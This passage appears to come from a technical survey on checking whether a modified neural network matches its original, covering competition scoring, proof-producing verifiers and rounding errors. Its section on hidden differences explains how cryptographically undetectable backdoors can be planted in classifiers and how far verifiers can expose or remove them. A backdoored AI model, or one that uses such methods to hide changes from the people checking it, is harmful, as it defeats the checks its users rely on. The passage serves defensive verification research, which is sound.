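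Rounding can make it unclear which of two tools is wrong. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could in principle both count as correct. Since 2026, the organisers have run each proposed counterexample in a fixed software setup, and another tool can lose points only if the counterexample meets the conditions exactly. A counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 0.0001 still earns points but doesn't overrule a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on how the reference program rounds.

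### Proofs that others can check

Most verifiers rely on a proof that their method is sound, like the one Teuber and colleagues give for differential zonotopes. People can overlook an error in such a proof, so some researchers have a computer check it. Athavale and colleagues did this for the core results behind TwoSafe, and Murray did it for the rounding margins. But a checked proof of the method doesn't show that the program implements it correctly. Murray's certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, and no one has formally verified it.

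A proof-producing verifier avoids this problem by writing out a proof for each answer, which a much simpler program can then check. Suppose the claim is that f − g never exceeds 0.1, and take the case where the ReLU in f is active and the one in g is inactive. In this case f − g = x1 − x2, and two facts are available: x1 ≤ 1 and 0.9·x1 − x2 ≤ 0. The proof only has to list the multipliers 0.1 and 1, because

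x1 − x2 = 0.1·x1 + 1·(0.9·x1 − x2) ≤ 0.1.

The checker confirms this addition using exact fractions, does the same for the other three combinations of active and inactive, and confirms that the four cases cover the whole region. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

A proof gets longer as the number of cases grows, and writing out TwoSafe's longest proof would take about 169,000 cases. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods each work only with a particular verifier. A correct proof that assumes exact arithmetic can still be false for the deployed program, as Murray showed with altered classifiers.

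### Differences hidden on purpose

Someone can also deliberately create a difference between two networks that testing can't find. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), assuming that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption much of internet security also relies on. The supplier of a classifier can add a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that queries both the original and the backdoored model has more than a negligible chance of finding even one input where they differ.

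This result is stronger than the earlier example, where a million random points missed a small cube, because a directed search might still have found the cube, but no efficient search by queries will find the backdoor.

A verifier is in a better position because it has the weights of both networks and doesn't need to find the input. Any sound bound is at least as large as the largest difference between the networks' outputs in the region. If the altered network's output differs from the original's by 5 somewhere in the region, a sound verifier can't prove that the gap stays below 0.1, however well someone tried to hide the difference.

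A failed proof is much less informative. VeryDiff couldn't settle 41% of the questions about a digit classifier and its pruned copy, even though nobody had hidden anything in either network. Suppose one replacement in 1,000 has a hidden change, and the verifier fails on all of these and on 41% of the rest. A failure then raises the chance of a hidden change only from 0.1% to about 0.24%.

Better verifiers may not always solve this. Goldwasser and her co-authors also proved a stronger theorem for two simple kinds of model with random weights. Under further cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish an altered model of these kinds from a clean one, even with access to all the weights and training data. A sound verifier can never certify an altered model as robust, because the backdoor makes that claim false. If an efficient, sound verifier certified most of the clean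 models, its results would distinguish them from the altered ones, which contradicts the theorem. So any such verifier must fail to certify nearly all the clean models as well. The theorem is about single models, but the same reasoning applies to pairs if honest and altered replacements are indistinguishable to someone who also has the original.

If an efficient verifier can certify most honest replacements, an altered one with a larger difference stands out because it fails certification. A buyer could refuse any replacement without a proven bound. Honest developers would then have to keep the weights close to the original's or train the replacement to be easy to verify.

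Sometimes a user can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed this in 2024 for tasks whose correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function with no constant term, its value at x equals its value at x + r minus its value at r. The user can pick r at random and query those two points instead of x, so an attacker who chose x can't control what the model receives. Most tasks people train neural networks on have no such simple pattern.

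An attack can succeed despite a small certified bound. A change of less than 0.1 in each score can still change the predicted class wherever the original network's top two scores differ by less than 0.2. The attacker can also make larger changes outside the certified region. If the original contains a backdoor, an exact copy contains it too, and the difference between the two networks is 0.

A bound for exact arithmetic can also miss changes that only appear when the program rounds, but a bound that includes the rounding margin covers them. For the copy of f that adds and subtracts 16,777,216, the margin is about 1, so the bound rises from 0 to about 1 and the user has reason to be suspicious. Similarly, Murray's certifier certified no images for the classifiers with added constants at the usual perturbation sizes.
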